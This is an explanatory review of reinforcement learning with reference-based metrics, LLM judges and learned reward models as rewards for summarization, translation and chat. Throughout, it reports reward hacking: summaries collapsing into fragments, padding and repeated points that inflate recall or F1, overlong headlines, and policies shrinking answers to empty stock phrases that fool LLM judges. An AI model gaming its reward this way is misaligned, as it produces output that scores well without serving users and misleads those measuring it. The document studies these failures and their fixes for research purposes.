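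Part of the gain was specific to the metric. The headline network trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 from imitation alone, while one trained on BLEU scored 9.32. The researchers evaluated the networks with the same two metrics, so the scores don't measure whether readers would have preferred the new headlines. In one example, the article warned that Greece would risk bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures, and the trained network's headline stated as fact that Greece "does not take radical measures".

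In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Google's researchers compared each translation with a reference by counting matching runs of one to four words, and used the lower of precision and recall as the reward. They sampled 15 translations per sentence, subtracted the average reward from each translation's reward, and kept a small imitation term in the loss. On English–French, this training raised the BLEU score of an ensemble of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters scored 500 examples from 0 to 6, and the average was 4.46 before the training and 4.44 after it, compared with 4.82 for human translations.

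The researchers suggested that 500 examples might be too few, that raters might not notice such a small gain in BLEU, or that BLEU might not measure what readers value. The ratings showed no harm but gave Google little reason to continue, and the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on production data.

The clearest early failure was in summarization. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compared a model trained by imitation, one trained with ROUGE-L as the reward, and one trained with both. For 100 news articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

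| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE scores and the lowest human ratings. Its summaries often ended in fragments. One about a Formula 1 race ended with "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." and still had a higher ROUGE-1 score than the imitation model's summary (50.00 against 41.58). With ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

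Adding the imitation loss back fixed the fragments and kept part of the gain in ROUGE. A likely reason for the fix is that the imitation loss penalizes ungrammatical text, while ROUGE doesn't measure grammar. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reanalyzed human ratings of summaries from the 2017 study and found that a language model's score tracked readability better than ROUGE did, but relevance less well.

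Limiting what the reward controls can also help. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used reinforcement learning to train the part of the system that chose sentences from the article, and a separate network rewrote them. People rated these summaries more relevant and readable than those of an earlier system. The two systems differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

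### Did the reward teach anything?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, cast doubt even on the gains in BLEU. They raised a translation model's BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73 by using BLEU as the reward. When they instead gave every translation a reward of 1, whatever its quality, the score rose to 30.72.

The researchers suspected that training had only made the model more confident in its existing choices. Suppose the model picks token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1. With a constant reward, each update makes the sampled token more likely. About nine updates in ten sample A and raise its probability a little, and one in ten samples B and lowers A's probability by about nine times as much, so the average change is zero. But training samples each context only a few times, and in most contexts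 it will sample only A, making A even more likely.

In simulations, the best token rose to first place within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. When the real translation model's first choice was wrong, the correct token was outside its top three about half the time.

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) found that the reward did matter when the model had something new to learn. They took a model trained on another kind of text and adapted it to translate talks. The table gives BLEU scores on the talks.

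| Training on the talks | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, one sample at a time | 22.62 |
| The same, with the average reward subtracted | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, five samples compared | 27.08 |
| Imitation of the reference translations | 29.38 |

No reward added much more than half a BLEU point to a model that had already learned from the talks, which may explain why Choshen and colleagues saw so little difference between their two rewards. Among the methods that used a reward, comparing several samples, as GRPO also does, helped most. Imitating the reference translations worked better, so a developer who had them would have had no reason to use the reward. Both studies measured success in BLEU, so they can't show whether the translations read better.

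### What stronger starting models fix

Chang and colleagues credit the avoidance of these early failures to stronger base models, better references and better algorithms, each of which addresses a different cause.

Starting from a strong model mostly solves the problem of finding text worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues could not get reinforcement learning to work from a random start, because an untrained network choosing among thousands of words almost never writes any. A modern policy often writes several reasonable answers to a prompt, so the reward only has to distinguish between them. Its text is also fluent from the start, so a short training run is less likely to produce fragments.

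If every answer in a group gets the same reward, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so the reward produces no update. Better references help because a policy that moves closer to them also moves toward better answers.

None of these changes makes BLEU sensitive to grammar or truth. A stronger model may exploit the metric more effectively, since it can write fluent padding where the 2017 summarizer wrote fragments.

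Some odd habits that models show after training do not come from the reward. Chang and colleagues' BLEU-trained Qwen models often opened with "Certainly!", though fewer than 1% of the reference answers contained the word. The researchers think GRPO amplified a tendency already present in the base model.

### Why recall rewards padding

Suppose the reference answer is again "Let the soil dry out before you water again." A short reply is "Let the soil dry out, then water." A second reply starts with the same sentence and adds filler: "You can fertilize again before summer if you like, and more light may help too." The table shows the scores for both replies, based on single words.

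| | Short reply | Padded reply |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 7 | 22 |
| Words matching the reference | 6 | 9 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| The lower of precision and recall | 0.67 | 0.41 |

The filler happens to contain "again", "before" and "you", which gives the padded reply perfect recall. If these were the only two replies in a group, training on recall would favor the padded one, while training on F1 or Google's score would favor the short one. RefAlign's reward was based on recall, and its answers also grew longer.

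The same thing happened when researchers trained a reward model to read two answers, criticize them and name the better one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that these models often choose the right answer for bad reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 44%. The researchers therefore added a reward for making the same points as a reference critique written by a human.

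The researchers first tested several ways of scoring the match against 49 hand-labeled critiques. Recall over all the human critic's points did best, with 46 correct verdicts out of 49 when Gemini did the comparing. But when the model was trained on this reward, it wrote far too many criticisms in order to cover every point, and its benchmark results got worse as its reward rose. The earlier test could not reveal this problem because the 49 critiques came from models that had not yet trained on the reward.

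Switching to F1 delayed the problem. In longer runs, the model began to repeat identical criticisms, write very long responses, and choose the better answer less often. Repetition can raise F1 if the scorer counts every copy. A critique with one valid point and two invalid ones has a precision of 1/3, but stating the valid point three times would raise that to 3/5. The researchers then told the scorer to check for repeated arguments first.

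*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loophole in emotion recognition. The model watches a video and lists words for the speaker's emotions. The score treats synonyms as one emotion, so adding a synonym carries no penalty, and each extra word is another chance to match the reference list. The trained model wrote long lists of redundant words.

The researchers tried three penalties for long lists. If the reference list has 3 words and the model gives 6, the strictest penalty multiplies the reward by 0.25, the middle one by 0.50 and the mildest by 0.61. All three stopped the long lists, and the test score fell from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05. Part of that small drop may have been the loss of undeserved credit for long lists, because the test used the same synonym rule as the reward. The strictest penalty also caused the reward to degrade during training,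 so the researchers preferred the other two.

### Better content in worse form

A length check can fail too. In *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Thai headlines for Chinese news. They had few Thai references, so a learned model scored how well each headline matched the Chinese source instead of a reference. This reward has the same weakness as recall, because a longer headline can cover more of the source.

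Their main reward had three safeguards:

- The reward was zero unless the text was mostly Thai and contained no Chinese characters.
- A penalty applied to text more than 2.5 times as long as the median in its batch.
- Another penalty applied when more than 15% of the four-token sequences were repeats.

A language model rated the results, with higher scores being better.

| Reward | Average length in characters | Events correct | Facts correct | Fluency |
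|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three safeguards | 532 | 2.89 | 2.36 | 2.19 |
| Language check only | 867 | 2.17 | 1.78 | 1.58 |
| Length limit based on the source text | 180 | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1.19 |

The reference headlines averaged 162 characters. Even with all three safeguards, the model's headlines were more than three times that long. One weakness of a limit based on the median is that it rises when all the headlines get longer together. If the median is 150 characters, the penalty starts at 375, but if the median reaches 500, it starts at 1,250. The limit based on the source text did keep headlines short, but the model then learned much less about conveying their meaning.

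The researchers also tried Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that corrects its bias toward long answers. The headlines still averaged 709 characters, which suggests that the reward was the main cause of their length. They also had the lowest ratings overall.

Another round of imitation training on 10,000 Thai headlines restored the form. A model judge then preferred the final model to the one trained only by imitation in 72.3% of 5,000 comparisons. On 100 long translations, the final model scored 3.52 for factual accuracy and the imitation-only model scored 2.68. Training on the reward had therefore been useful, even though the model was unusable at the end of that stage. As in the 2017 summarization study, imitation training repaired the damage from training on the reward.

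An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Su, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), did use reference answers. It rewarded Tibetan text for having an embedding close to the reference's. The embedding network places a sentence and its translation near each other, so text that mixes Tibetan and Chinese can score high. Without a separate language check, the policy often wrote such mixtures. Adding a length constraint didn't improve the translations, and it lowered the model's score on a Chinese reading test by about two points.

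In this study, a lower overlap score also did not always mean worse answers. On headlines, the reward-trained model scored lower on ROUGE-L than a model trained by imitation on all the data (0.253 against 0.310), but a model judge preferred the reward-trained model's headlines 51.2% to 35.1%. On translation, where fewer different answers are acceptable, the judge preferred the imitation model's output 59.2% to 33.5%.

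### Judges that accept answers with no content

A language model that checks answers against a reference can recognize a paraphrase but can also make mistakes that BLEU would not. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that several models often accepted answers that had no content or consisted only of a stock opening phrase. In one training run, the policy's answers shrank to such phrases because the judge kept rewarding them. Training a judge on answers with no content, labeled as wrong, made it much more reliable.

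Ordinary agreement studies will miss this failure because their test sets contain hardly any empty answers. A developer can easily check for it by giving the judge blank and formulaic answers before training. The risk also depends on how training uses the judge. Shi and colleagues had their judge compare complete answers from a competent policy once, before DPO, so an empty answer could have affected training only if it appeared in that sample and beat a real one. In a long GRPO run that scores answers one at a time, a single wrongly accepted phrase can be rewarded again each time the policy repeats it.

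### Learned reward models fail too

Scores from reward models trained on preference pairs can also rise without the answers improving. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

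They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. When they sampled n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the small reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, R peaks at 1 when d is 2, or after choosing from about 150 answers. At d = 3 it has fallen to 0.75. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak.

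Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, sometimes within a single pass over the data. People also disliked the very long answers that a reward model had encouraged in Li and colleagues' experiment. The repeated criticisms that Wang and colleagues observed also appeared in long runs where a learned model predicted how well the output matched human critiques.

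Reference answers have one advantage over a learned reward model. On a training prompt, a score such as F1 is highest when the answer contains the same words as the reference, so maximizing it leads to something close to a good answer. A learned reward model may give its highest score to text unlike anything in its training data. Recall lacks this protection, since any text that contains the whole reference gets the maximum score. The protection is also weaker on new prompts, where the policy has no reference to reproduce and can only apply habits that raised the score in training. In the three-answer basil example, one such habit was to abandon the most common good answer.

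### Comparing them at equal pressure

To compare the two kinds of reward fairly, researchers need to optimize each by the same amount and ask people about the results. Choosing the best of n answers makes this easy. If there are no ties, the KL divergence from the original policy is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

whichever score does the choosing. With 64 answers it is 3.17.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with reward models trained on human comparisons as ways to choose among summaries of Reddit posts. People's ratings of the chosen summaries peaked with less optimization under ROUGE, and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about half the time on summaries from a model trained on human feedback. Optimizing a policy too far against a reward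 model also eventually lowered people's ratings.

This is strong evidence against ROUGE for that task, but the people who wrote the posts also wrote the reference summaries, and labelers often preferred the models' summaries. The reward models had also learned from comparisons of the same kind of summary. A developer today might have references from a much better writer and only a general-purpose reward model as the alternative.

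No one seems to have repeated the comparison on open-ended chat with human judges and references from a strong teacher. Chang and colleagues trained one policy with BLEU and another with their reward model for the same number of updates, but that can move two policies by different distances. Their human evaluation compared only the final models, so it can't show whether either run had already passed its best point.
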